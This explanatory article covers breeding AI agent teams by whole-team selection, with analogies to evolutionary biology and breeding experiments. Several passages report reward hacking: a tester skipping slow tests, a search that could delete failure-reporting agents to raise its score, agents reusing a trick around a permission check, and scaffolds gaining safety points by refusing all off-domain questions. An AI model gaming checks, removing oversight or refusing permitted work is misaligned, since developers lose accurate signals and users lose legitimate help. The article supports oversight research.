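# Overseeing AI teams that are selected as whole groups

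## What it means to select a team as a whole

An AI team is a group of AI models that work together on one task. For example, one may plan a piece of software, another write it, and a third test it. Developers mostly design such teams by hand, but they can also breed them by making many versions of a team, measuring what each version achieves as a whole, keeping the best ones, and altering copies of those to get the next batch. Engineers bred teams of simulated robots this way long before language models could write code, and researchers now apply the method to teams of language models. The developer doesn't have to decide how each member should behave, so the resulting team may have working habits that nobody chose or has examined.

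### Twenty versions of a coding team

Suppose a developer sets up a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer to repair bugs in a company's software. Each is an *agent*, which is one model with its instructions, tools and memory, acting on a task. Together they form a *team*, a group of agents that work on one task and receive a joint result. The team's *scaffold* is the code and prompts that set its roles, message routes and order of work.

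The developer writes twenty versions of the team. In some, the tester sees the plan, while in others it sees only the finished code. A few use a stronger model for the planner, and one has no reviewer. Each version is a *variant*, and the twenty together are the *population*. Every variant works through the same fifty bug reports, and the developer counts how many of its repairs pass hidden tests. That count is the variant's *fitness*, which determines how likely the developer is to keep or copy it. Suppose the best variant repairs 31 bugs and the worst 12. The developer keeps the top five, discards the rest, and makes three altered copies of each survivor, which brings the population back to twenty for the next round. A variant's *lineage* is the record of its ancestors and what changed at each step.

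The numbers are invented, but the procedure is close to real ones. *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, describes a program that improves a pool of team configurations, seeded with human designs, through selection, mutation (altering one parent) and crossover (combining two parents).

A developer who instead trains each agent on its own feedback writes a separate measure for every role, rewarding the planner for plans that the coder can follow, the tester for errors found, and the reviewer for objections that turn out to be right. Each measure defines good work in that role, and the developer can check the agent against it. A developer who selects whole teams never writes these definitions. The bug count rewards the joint result, so any division of work that raises the count is acceptable.

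Suppose one variant in the third round has a tester that skips slow tests. The team gets through more bug reports before its time runs out, and the hidden tests happen to miss most of the errors the tester lets through, so the variant ranks in the top five. By the sixth round, every team in the population may descend from it and have a tester that skips slow tests, although no one asked for this.

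### When selection produces evolution

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles that selection requires: individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). The population will change as long as all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject and offers two reformulations.

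The principles carry over to AI teams because they are very general. Lewontin pointed out that they specify no mechanism of inheritance. Inheritance requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, whether it comes from genes or from culture, so a copied text file of instructions is enough. The principles also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Most importantly here, the principles apply to populations as well as to organisms, so if "individual" is replaced with "team", they describe how one kind of team comes to outnumber another.

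For the coding teams, variation comes from the developer's edits. Differences in fitness come from the bug count, provided that the count is precise enough to distinguish the variants, which can be difficult. Rosser and Foerster (2025) evolved the scaffolds of language-model teams in *AgentBreeder* and found that the improvement from one generation to the next was often marginal. To get a clearer signal, they balanced their test questions so that a single baseline agent had answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly.

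Inheritance can fail even when the copying is perfect. If the same team repairs 31 bugs on Monday and 22 on Tuesday, scores depend partly on luck. The top five variants are then partly the luckiest five, and their copies will fall back toward the average, so even heavy selection will have changed little. A stricter version of the conditions also requires that the trait help cause the success. A new instruction for the reviewer may spread through the population only because it was in a variant that won for another reason. Someone who later finds that instruction in every surviving team therefore cannot conclude that it was useful, or that it was harmless.

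Developers score and copy whole AI teams by design, which mostly avoids the long dispute in biology over how often selection acts on whole groups. Lewontin remarked in 1970 that theories of selection above and below the individual were plentiful but direct evidence for them was almost absent. In a 2026 paper on AI systems that can evolve, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call arrangements like the developer's "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. They contrast these with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The boundary between the two may shift. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) says humans will decide, "at least initially", which systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages grow. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,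 object that regulators can do little with the breeder and ecosystem labels until someone attaches measurable thresholds to them.

### Three questions to put to any system

Papers use "evolving" for many different procedures, including some that involve no selection. To tell them apart, we can ask three questions that follow from the three conditions: what does the process vary, what does it score, and what does it copy?

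A process can vary much more than the wording of prompts. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Teams*, describe a team by its roles, coordination (how the agents interact) and knowledge management (how they store and share what they learn), all of which can change from one version to the next. The number of members can change too. The team in *Evolve as a Team* (2026) added two workers while adapting to one set of long tasks.

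The selection process may score only part of what the developer cares about. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations. Such an evaluator can favor unsafe updates round after round without malfunctioning.

Whether a bad habit persists can depend on what the process copies. The same paper compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too. The example is hypothetical and concerns single agents, but it applies directly to teams. A bad habit stored in an agent's memory disappears with the variant if the developer copies only the scaffold, but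 passes to later variants if the developer copies the memory as well.

Cao and colleagues' system tries to speed up programs for graphics processors. A supervising agent watches one team at work, diagnoses why progress has stalled and designs the next team, which inherits a shared file system of code, lessons and past design decisions. On one task the supervisor went through more than a hundred team configurations. The system has plenty of variation, a clear score (the speed of the program) and rich inheritance, but it has no population of rival teams competing for a place in the next round. The supervisor's diagnosis replaces the ranking used in the coding example. The results are therefore evidence about teams that an AI redesigns step by step, and only indirectly about teams that survive a competition.

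### Who is alike, and who earns the score

Two further choices shape what selection can produce, and *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) describes both for robots. The first is whether to use a *homogeneous team*, whose members share the same control rules, or a *heterogeneous team*, whose members have different ones. The second is the *level of selection*, which is whether the developer scores and keeps individual agents, regardless of which team they worked in, or whole teams. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

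| | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Homogeneous team** | Eight copies of one search agent look for relevant court rulings. The developer finds the copy with the most hits in any team and builds a new team from eight clones of an altered version. | Eight copies of one support agent share an inbox. The developer counts the complaints that each team resolves and builds new teams from altered versions of the best team's agent. |
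| **Heterogeneous team** | Five translators with different instructions divide up a manual. The developer grades each translator's pages and fills the new teams with altered copies of the best translators from all the teams. | A planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer repair bugs. The developer counts the repairs of each team and copies the best teams with changes. |

Members of a homogeneous team need not behave alike. Waibel and colleagues compare them to the cells of a body, which carry the same genes but still specialize. This makes language-model teams hard to classify. A planner and a tester that run on the same model with different instructions have different control rules, so their team is heterogeneous. But robotics researchers call some teams genetically homogeneous even though each member follows its own section of a shared genome, and a scaffold file with four role prompts looks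 rather similar to such a genome.

Waibel and colleagues sorted earlier work by these two choices and found that most of it used homogeneous teams with team selection. Authors who gave reasons said that such teams are easy to use, need fewer evaluations and cope better when a member breaks down. Those who preferred heterogeneous teams cited flexible behavior and tasks that need specialists. Authors rarely discussed the level of selection, though it does matter. In the group's own experiment with simulated foraging robots, the best of the four combinations depended on how much cooperation the task required.

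The term "team selection" also covers processes that copy different things. The developer in the coding example copies a team intact, so a tester and a reviewer who work well together stay together. In the robot algorithm for heterogeneous teams, the program picks two high-scoring teams, draws one member at random from each, and combines those two into a single new robot. It repeats this for every place in every new team. The program scores whole teams, but it passes on individual members and places them among new teammates. Later coding teams can therefore inherit a habit that depends on two particular members, while the robot algorithm would probably break up such a habit within a generation.

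### Why select teams, and what goes out of sight

The main attraction of team selection is that joint results are easy to score. A developer can check whether a bug is fixed, but deciding who deserves the credit is much harder, because a repair may owe everything to a warning from the tester that the coder at first ignored. Waibel and colleagues note that individual contributions to a team's performance are often difficult to estimate or even to monitor. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists what a proper diagnosis would require: what each agent observed, what it told the others, and how the recipient used the information. Team selection requires none of this, since the developer only has to rank twenty scores.

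The people responsible for a team selected as a whole know how well it scores but not how its members produce that score, which makes the team hard to oversee. Checking the members one at a time may not reveal this. For example, a tester that skips slow tests could look faultless in a trial without a time limit. No design document explains the habit either, because it arose from an edit that happened to improve the team's score.

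Selecting a team by its overall score can lead to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, used an evolutionary program to rewrite the code of a software team that began as a coder, a tester and a reviewer. According to the project's ADRS write-up, the score was 1/(1 + total failures), where an automated annotator counted the failures in the record of each run. Over 46 iterations the score rose from 0.136 to 0.50, or from about seven failures per run to about one. But without strict guardrails, the search could also raise the score by deleting the agents responsible for reporting failures, because failures that go undetected don't lower it. The search selected whole teams, so this is direct evidence of the risk, though from a single case study.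 Anyone who opens the code can see that an agent is missing, but a slightly more lenient instruction to a tester would be much harder to notice.

One response is to include safety in the score. In April 2025 a commenter called Peter proposed this for whole groups of agents, in an Effective Altruism Forum reply to Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), an essay on how genomes keep selfish genes in check. Swarms of agents would compete on both safety and performance in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and the developers would amplify the swarm that did better. Peter hoped this would give members some incentive to enforce norms within their group against deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Peter also suggested shuffling the membership from time to time. This fits the essay's argument that a gene with unpredictable future partners does best,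 in the long run, by helping to build a fit organism. Elmore answered that the idea of competing swarms had come up a few times before and that people used to think it too computationally intensive. The objection has some force, because one round of the coding example takes a thousand team runs and yields twenty numbers. Elmore also named the closest biological parallel, hens that breeders select as groups. These hens yield more overall than hens selected individually for high yields, because they are less aggressive.

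The proposal is two paragraphs long and includes no experiment. It appeals to incentives but doesn't need to, because groups that police themselves would spread under such a scheme even if no agent knew about the competition. The safety score is a harder problem, since it can be exploited like any other score. When Rosser and Foerster selected scaffolds for both capability and safety, some scaffolds gained safety points by declining every question outside their domain, and only a separate helpfulness test revealed this.

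## How selection between teams and within teams combine

When a developer copies whole teams, every member succeeds or fails together with its teammates. Many selection processes also include *within-team selection*, where some members multiply faster than others in the same team. For example, a company might give its best teams more computing time and also replace the lowest-scoring agents in each team with copies of the highest-scoring ones. An agent that keeps its findings to itself could then outscore its teammates while making the team worse. Whether this hoarding spreads depends on how the agent's advantage within its team compares with the harm to the team, and biologists use an equation to put both effects on the same scale.

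### The Price equation

George Price, working in London, published the equation in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

z is the amount of the trait in one individual. If the trait is sharing, z could be 1 for an agent that shares its findings and 0 for one that doesn't. Fitness, w, here means the number of copies the individual leaves. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and Δ marks a change over one generation. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait, while Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its copies. E is an average over all individuals.

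Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. Each individual's difference from the average fitness is multiplied by its difference from the average trait, and the covariance is the average of these products. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. E(w · Δz) covers changes during copying, such as a developer's edits, and is zero if all copies are exact.

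*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the Price equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. The equation therefore holds for any population, whatever makes some individuals fitter than others, so its fit to data is not evidence for any particular theory.

To separate teams from members, Frank applies the equation twice. The first application treats each team as if it were one individual, with the average trait and average fitness of its members. What happens inside the teams then appears as a change during copying, and a second application, to the members of each team, accounts for that change. If the members' copies are exact, the result is:

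Δz̄ = { Cov(W, Z) + E[cov(w, z)] } / w̄

W is a team's average fitness and Z is its average trait value. Cov(W, Z) compares teams with one another and is the between-team term. The lower-case cov(w, z) compares the members of a single team, and E now averages it over all teams to give the within-team term. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the same partition to competition between and within firms. If teams differ in size, larger ones have to count for more. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) weights both terms by relative group size, so they add up exactly to the total effect of selection.

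### Sharers and hoarders

Suppose two teams of ten agents do research. Sharers pass on what they find, and hoarders don't. Team A has eight sharers and two hoarders, and team B has two sharers and eight hoarders. Everyone benefits from their team's shared findings, so an agent's fitness is 1 plus the fraction of sharers in its team. But sharing takes time, which lowers each sharer's fitness by 0.2.

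| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharers before selection** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Fitness of a sharer** | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 on average |
| **Fitness of a hoarder** | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
| **Average fitness** | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| **Sharers after selection** | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

The proportion of sharers falls within each team but rises overall. This is possible because most sharers are in team A, which leaves 16.4 copies on average, while team B leaves 11.6.

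The equation shows how large each effect is. Team A is 0.3 above average in sharing and 0.24 above average in fitness, and team B is equally far below average in both. The between-team term is therefore 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. Inside each team, the variance in sharing is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and each sharer is 0.2 less fit than a hoarder, so the within-team term is 0.16 × −0.2 = −0.032. The two terms add up to 0.040. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.40 gives 0.029, the rise from 50% to 52.9%.

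If the developer copies whole teams intact, hoarders can no longer be copied more often than the sharers on their own team, so the within-team term is zero. This leaves the between-team term, 0.072 / 1.40 = 0.051, and the share of sharers rises to 55.1%. In this example, competition within teams cancels a little under half of the gain from competition between teams.

### What keeps teams different

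Selection between teams can act only on differences between teams, and these can disappear. Suppose both teams keep growing under the original rule and nobody re-forms them. Team A outgrows team B, so the overall share of sharers climbs to about 60% by the fifth round. But hoarders also keep gaining inside team A. Once team A makes up most of the population, selection between teams has little left to act on, and the share of sharers falls toward zero.

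Mixing the members has a similar drawback. Suppose the developer fills the new teams with unaltered copies of members drawn at random from high-scoring teams, much as the robot algorithm for heterogeneous teams does. This would also remove within-team selection, because the draw ignores how each member did. In the example, sharers would again reach 55.1% on average after one round. But the new teams would all contain roughly the same mixture, so in the next round the share of sharers would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points if the developer had kept the teams intact. Peter's forum proposal to shuffle the members of competing swarms would have the same drawback.

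Small teams differ from one another by chance more than large teams do. If a program fills teams at random from a population that is half sharers, the proportion of sharers varies 16 times as much between teams of four as between teams of 64, measured by variance. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a matching pattern from simulated cultural evolution, in which language-model agents carried either selfish or collective instructions. Selfish instructions came to dominate in every game when groups had 64 members, but collective instructions remained common in two of the games when groups had four. The paper tentatively attributes this persistence to group selection.

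In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which the conflict between an agent and its group is easy to calculate. Six agents start with 40 units each and pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a known probability that they all lose whatever they have left. Unless that loss is certain, an agent that pays less than another in the same game can expect to earn more, whether or not the group reaches 120. The researchers measured how much five language models earned in various mixtures, then simulated a population in which agents tend to switch to the model used by a higher earner.

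When the population was a single group of six, selection favored Qwen3-235B, a model that usually stopped paying in the last round. With a 90% risk of loss, groups of the favored models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. When the risk was moderate or high, selection in a randomly mixed population of 30 instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always pays exactly its share. A larger population changes more than whom an agent competes with, so this isn't a clean comparison of two levels of selection.

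Neither study copied whole teams. Huynh and colleagues cite a closer test by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), who found that evolving prompts collapse into defection under individual selection but stay prosocial under group selection.

### Beetles, hens and quail

Animal breeders compared selecting groups with selecting individuals long before anyone could do so with AI agents. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work. In one of the earliest experiments, Michael Wade put flour beetles in randomly formed groups and selected groups for larger or smaller population size. Group selection worked in both directions, but individual selection for larger populations made the next generation's populations smaller.

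The best-known experiment used laying hens, which often peck their cage mates, sometimes to death. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each rooster's daughters together in a nine-hen cage, then kept or rejected the whole family based on the hens' survival and egg production. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone.

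*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a comparison in which selecting the most productive individual hens had made pecking worse. The group-selected hens descended from a sample of a commercial line, and some of their relatives were kept as an unselected control line. About twenty years after taking that sample, the researchers took a second from the commercial line, which the company had kept selecting for productivity in single-bird cages. They put all three kinds of hen into 12-bird cages, with untrimmed beaks and full light. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the individually selected ones.

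In single-bird cages, however, the individually selected hens laid the most eggs and the group-selected hens came second. A breeder who tested birds only in isolation would therefore have chosen the line that did worst when housed with other birds. The individually selected hens came from a separate commercial program rather than a parallel arm of the experiment, so some of the difference may have causes other than how the hens were selected.

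Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, ran a better-controlled test. They bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days of age, with 16 birds in each cage. The lines differed only in housing. Cagemates in one line all had the same father, while those in the other were assigned at random, except that no two shared a father. Birds that died before the weighing, usually from fighting or cannibalism, counted as weighing zero. In both lines, the researchers used the same statistical procedure to estimate each bird's genetic merit and bred from the birds with the highest estimates.

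The breeding rounds overlapped, with five rounds to a generation. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the random cages, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Over the last nine rounds, 6.6% of the birds in family cages and 8.5% of those in random cages died from fighting and cannibalism. An aggressive quail in a random cage harms birds from other families, but in a family cage it harms relatives that share many of its genes, and their low weights reduce its own estimated merit.

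A homogeneous AI team is the extreme case of family housing. Its members have no inherited differences, so the within-team term of the Price equation is zero. Even individual selection then always moves the trait in the intended direction, as Ellen and colleagues note for groups of clones.

The method has smaller effects on farms. Ellen and colleagues describe six generations of selection against cannibalism within a breeding company's ordinary operations. The birds being considered for breeding lived alone, and the breeders judged them by how long their relatives survived in family cages. In the three generations for which the review gives results, hens from the high-survival line outlived those from the low-survival line by 26 to 29 days, but in one of those generations the high-survival hens died 12 days sooner than the control hens. Selection was weak because survival data arrived late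 in the birds' lives, and cannibalism also varied with crowding, light and climate.

### Direct and indirect effects

Breeders explain these results by dividing an animal's genetic influence into a *direct effect* on its own result and an *indirect effect* on the results of its group mates. For deaths from pecking, the direct effect is how well a hen avoids being pecked to death, and the indirect effect is how much it endangers the others. In a coding team, a tester's direct effect might be the number of errors it reports, and its indirect effect might be how much its clear reports improve the coder's work.

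In the model that Ellen and colleagues use, an animal's result is the sum of its own direct effect and the indirect effects of all its group mates, plus influences that it doesn't inherit. An animal in a group of n expresses its direct effect once, in its own result, and its indirect effect n − 1 times, once in each group mate. Its total breeding value, meaning its full heritable influence on the population's average, is therefore:

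total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × indirect effect

The variance of this quantity determines how much selection can change it. It equals the variance of the direct effects, plus 2(n − 1) times the covariance between direct and indirect effects, plus (n − 1)² times the variance of the indirect effects.

In the quail, the direct effects had a variance of 24.60 and the indirect effects a variance of only 1.04. The covariance was −1.2, so birds with genes for fast growth tended to reduce their cage mates' growth. With 16 birds in a cage, the total heritable variance is 24.60 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 225 × 1.04 = 222.6.

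This is more than the variance in weight among the birds. For unrelated cage mates, that variance is 24.60 + 15 × 1.04 + 124.5, or about 165, where 124.5 is the part that the birds don't inherit. The variance in total breeding values can be larger because each bird's weight contains the indirect effects of 15 different cage mates, which partly cancel out, but selection can shift all 15 in the same direction. The variance of the indirect effects therefore counts 15 times in the weights and 225 times in the total breeding values.

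A bird's own weight is a poor guide to its total breeding value. If its cage mates are unrelated, the covariance between the two is only 24.60 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, because reduced growth in the cage mates offsets most of the gain from direct effects. This agrees with the almost flat result in the random cages. If the conflict between growth and tolerance had been slightly stronger, the covariance would have been negative, and selecting the heaviest birds would have produced lighter ones.

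The covariance can also be positive. Mink that bite more also receive more bites, so selecting individuals with few bite marks should reduce biting too. A change in indirect effects may not show up in the trait that breeders score. After one generation of selection on pigs' indirect effects on growth, the two lines grew equally fast, but pigs from the line with favorable indirect effects bit other pigs' ears less and damaged their tails less.

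### Weighting individual and group results

A breeder doesn't have to choose between scoring individuals and scoring groups. Muir and colleagues describe an index that combines both:

index = own result + g × (sum of the group mates' results)

The weight g sets the strength of selection between groups. If g is 0, the breeder selects individuals. If g is 1, every member of a group gets the same score, which amounts to group selection. Suppose one support agent resolves 12 complaints while its teammates together resolve 6, and another agent resolves 10 while its teammates resolve 18. The first agent ranks higher on individual results. With g = 0.2, the indexes are 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 13.2 and 10 + 0.2 × 18 = 13.6, so the second agent ranks higher.

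How much weight selection needs to put on the group depends on how similar its members are. Muir and colleagues calculated that pure group selection gives the largest gain for the quail. If cage mates are at least half siblings, a group weight of 0.2 achieves almost the same gain. With unrelated birds, a weight of 0.2 achieves most of the gain, and a weight of about 0.8 is needed to closely match pure group selection. The paper's abstract extends the half-sibling result to groups of any composition, which is a stronger claim than the paper's results support.

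Ellen and colleagues calculated the same interaction for the survival of laying hens. The table shows the predicted gain in days for a fixed intensity of selection. Direct and indirect effects conflict in the crossbred hens but act in the same direction in the purebred hens.

| | Unrelated cage mates | Half siblings | Full siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purebred, individual selection** | 9.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
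| **Purebred, group selection** | 9.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| **Crossbred, individual selection** | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| **Crossbred, group selection** | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

Group selection matters most where individuals succeed at the expense of others. When an individual's success goes together with that of the others and the group members are unrelated, group selection brings no advantage.

The main drawback of group selection is a loss of variety. Breeders who keep whole families soon have few families left, which leads to inbreeding and limits later progress. A population of AI teams can lose variety in the same way. An intermediate weighting of group and individual results preserves more lineages, but unlike group selection, it requires a result for each individual.

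The breeder can also try to estimate direct and indirect effects separately and select on their sum, which in theory is the best method. In a companion experiment with randomly housed quail, this raised weight by 0.52 grams per round, more than individual selection did but less than half the gain from family cages. Muir and colleagues point out that reliable estimates of the two effects are hard to obtain, and they are also hard to obtain for the members of an AI team.

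### Is group selection just kin selection?

Biologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether group selection is a distinct process. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards used it to explain why animals might limit their own reproduction for the good of the group. Critics replied that individuals who didn't limit their reproduction would take over the group. Group selection works best when groups are small, consist of relatives, rarely exchange members and sometimes die out entirely, and most biologists thought this combination too rare to matter in nature.

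The rival explanation was kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, a costly helpful trait spreads if r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others and r is their relatedness to the helper. Relatedness can be a purely statistical measure of how much more alike the members of a group are than individuals picked at random, so it doesn't require common ancestry.

Both accounts give the same result for the sharers and hoarders. The cost of sharing, c, is 0.2. The benefit, b, is 1, because going from no sharers to all sharers in a team raises everyone's fitness by 1. Relatedness, r, is the variance between teams divided by the total variance, 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, if each agent counts as one of its own teammates. So r × b − c = 0.16, which is positive, and sharing spreads. Multiplying 0.16 by the total variance of 0.25 and dividing by the average fitness of 1.40 gives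 0.029, the same change as the two-level Price equation gave.

Many biologists think this equivalence settles the matter. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues called kin and group selection "two concepts but one process" in the title of a 2007 paper. Others, such as Charles Goodnight, think both perspectives are needed to fully understand social evolution. The argument intensified in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that kin selection theory explains less than its supporters believe. In a reply, 137 biologists accused them of misunderstanding the theory and misrepresenting the evidence.

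Much of the dispute is about what happens in nature, where nobody arranges the groups. Breeders and AI developers can create the conditions that critics consider rare. They can also use either account to decide what to do, because making a team's members more alike raises relatedness (r) in Hamilton's rule and shifts variance from within teams to between teams in the Price equation.

### When members don't affect each other

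A more practical weakness of the two-level Price equation is that its between-team term can be positive even if teammates have no influence on one another. Suppose that the ten agents in each team work on separate tasks, and that skilled agents leave 1.5 copies and unskilled agents leave 1, regardless of their team. Team A has eight skilled agents and team B has two. Team A then has the higher average fitness, and the between-team term is 0.045 out of a total of 0.125. More than a third of the change looks like group selection, although team membership has no effect on how many copies an agent leaves.

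One remedy is *contextual analysis*, a regression method that biologists took from the social sciences. It predicts each individual's fitness from its own trait and the average trait of its group. Group selection is present only if the group average still matters after accounting for the individual's own trait. For the skilled agents, the group average makes no further difference, so the method finds no group selection. For the sharers, the regression recovers the rule that generated the example, with an effect of 1 for the team's fraction of sharers and −0.2 for being a sharer. The team's contribution to the change is then 0.09 and the individual's is −0.05. The total is still 0.040, which the Price partition divided into 0.072 and −0.032.

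Contextual analysis has the opposite problem in other cases. Suppose the developer gives teams A and B exactly ten places each in the next round. The between-team term of the Price equation is then zero, which seems right because neither team can outgrow the other. Contextual analysis still finds a positive group effect, because a sharer leaves slightly more copies in team A than in team B, and so does a hoarder. The Price partition is therefore suited to measuring how far successful teams drive the change, while contextual analysis is more useful for finding out whether an agent's teammates affect its success.

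If teams with cautious reviewers keep winning, the between-team term will be positive whether the reviewers help their teammates or just do their own part well.

### The same equation in learning algorithms

Frank extends the Price equation from living populations to machine learning. The covariance of fitness and a trait equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Many training algorithms have the same structure. They compute which direction of change in the model's parameters would improve performance, then scale the step by some measure of how far it is sensible to move. Frank shows that natural selection and common training methods are special cases of one formula, which also has terms for bias (such as momentum carried over from earlier steps) and random noise.

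The two-level equation applies to algorithms that learn at two speeds. In *population-based training*, many agents train in parallel, and the program periodically replaces a weak agent with an altered copy of a strong one. Each agent's own training corresponds to within-group change, and the copying corresponds to selection between groups. The "group" here is a single agent, so an algorithm can have two levels of selection without containing any teams.

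Frank also distinguishes algorithms by whether they pass on what an individual has learned. In a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings brings success. Selection alone has almost no differences to act on, because every other string is equally bad. But individuals can also try random changes during their lifetimes. Those that start close to the target are more likely to find it and so tend to leave more copies, even though they pass on only their original string. Selection then improves the starting point for learning. If an algorithm passes on the learned version instead, it accumulates solutions to the particular problems individuals faced. The same happens when a developer copies a team's memories along with its scaffold.

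Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured the terms of the equation in single language models during reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they earn a high reward. They treated the possible answers as the population and the change in each answer's probability as its fitness. In one experiment, they trained a small model on arithmetic word problems and followed 15 of its internal features, none of which the reward measured. They updated only the layers after the one where they read the features, which reduced the transmission term to zero. Across three training runs, the changes they calculated from the covariance correlated at 0.98 with the changes they measured directly.

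Since the equation is true by definition, the close match mainly confirms that a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. This makes the equation useful for monitoring, including for harmful traits that nobody rewards. *PRICE-RL*, a 2026 algorithm for designing biological sequences, already uses the balance between selection and transmission as a warning sign of reward hacking. But Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for changes between two checkpoints and doesn't forecast later ones. A forecast would also require a model of how the covariance changes during training. The same limit applies to teams, where sharers who gain 2.9 points in one round may lose points in a later one, depending on how different the teams still are.

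## Team selection in simulated robots and game-playing agents

Before language models could work in teams, researchers studied team selection in simulated robots and then in neural networks that play games. Most of this work dates from 2007 to 2019, and researchers have since moved on to evolving the prompts and scaffolds of language-model teams. The older experiments are still useful because it was practical to run them for hundreds of generations and repeat them many times. Some also varied the level of selection while keeping everything else the same.

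### Four ways to breed foraging robots

Waibel and colleagues simulated teams of ten small robots that pushed tokens to one side of a 50-centimeter square arena. Each robot had a few distance sensors, a simple camera and a small neural network that turned their readings into wheel speeds. The robot's genome, a string of 256 bits, set the strength of the network's connections.

The researchers compared four algorithms, one for each combination of team composition and level of selection. Each started with 100 teams with random genomes. After each generation, the program drew parents with probability proportional to their scores, occasionally mixed the genomes of two parents, and flipped each bit of the resulting genome with 5% probability. The algorithms differed in how they filled the new teams.

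| | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Homogeneous team** | Draw two high-scoring robots from any teams, make one genome from them and clone it ten times. | Draw two high-scoring teams, make one genome from theirs and clone it ten times. |
| **Heterogeneous team** | For each of the ten places, draw two high-scoring robots from any teams and make a new genome from them. | For each of the ten places, draw two high-scoring teams, pick a random member of each and make a new genome from them. |

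A team's score was the sum of its members' scores over a three-minute trial, averaged over ten trials. There were three tasks:

- In individual foraging, the arena held six small tokens. One robot could push a small token, and it earned one point for doing so.
- In cooperative foraging, the arena held four large tokens, which took at least two robots to push. Each delivery earned one point for every member of the team, including those that hadn't helped.
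- In the third task, the arena held both kinds of token, with the same rewards.

The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times on each task for 300 generations, which adds up to about 410 years of simulated foraging. They then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

### Why the best method depended on the task

When the arena held only small tokens, heterogeneous teams under individual selection scored highest. Their population contained 1,000 different genomes, while 100 teams of clones contained only 100. The advantage disappeared once the researchers gave all the algorithms the same number of genomes and the same number of tests per genome.

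Heterogeneous teams under team selection did worst, even after this correction. A poor forager with strong teammates could leave more descendants than a good forager in a weak team. If the ten robots' scores vary independently, each robot accounts for a tenth of the variation in the team's total. By the two-level Price equation, selection for good foragers is then a tenth as strong as when the program selects robots by their own scores.

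When the arena held only large tokens, the best homogeneous teams scored up to 70% higher than heterogeneous ones. The level of selection made no difference, because all the members of a team received the same score. To find out why teams of clones did better, the researchers again equalized the number of genomes, but the gap remained. They then also gave five points to each of the two robots that pushed a large token, instead of one point to each of the ten members. Individual selection could now favor the robots that did the work, and it produced better heterogeneous teams than team selection did, but teams of clones still outperformed both. Waibel and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder to evolve in a heterogeneous team because each robot has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a clone only has to coordinate with copies of itself.

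Clones also scored highest when the arena held both kinds of token. A large token was worth ten points to the team and a small one was worth one. Even so, heterogeneous teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Suppose two robots deliver a large token while a third delivers a small one. The third robot then has two points, and every other robot, including the two that pushed the large token, has one. Individual selection therefore favors robots that leave the large tokens to others.

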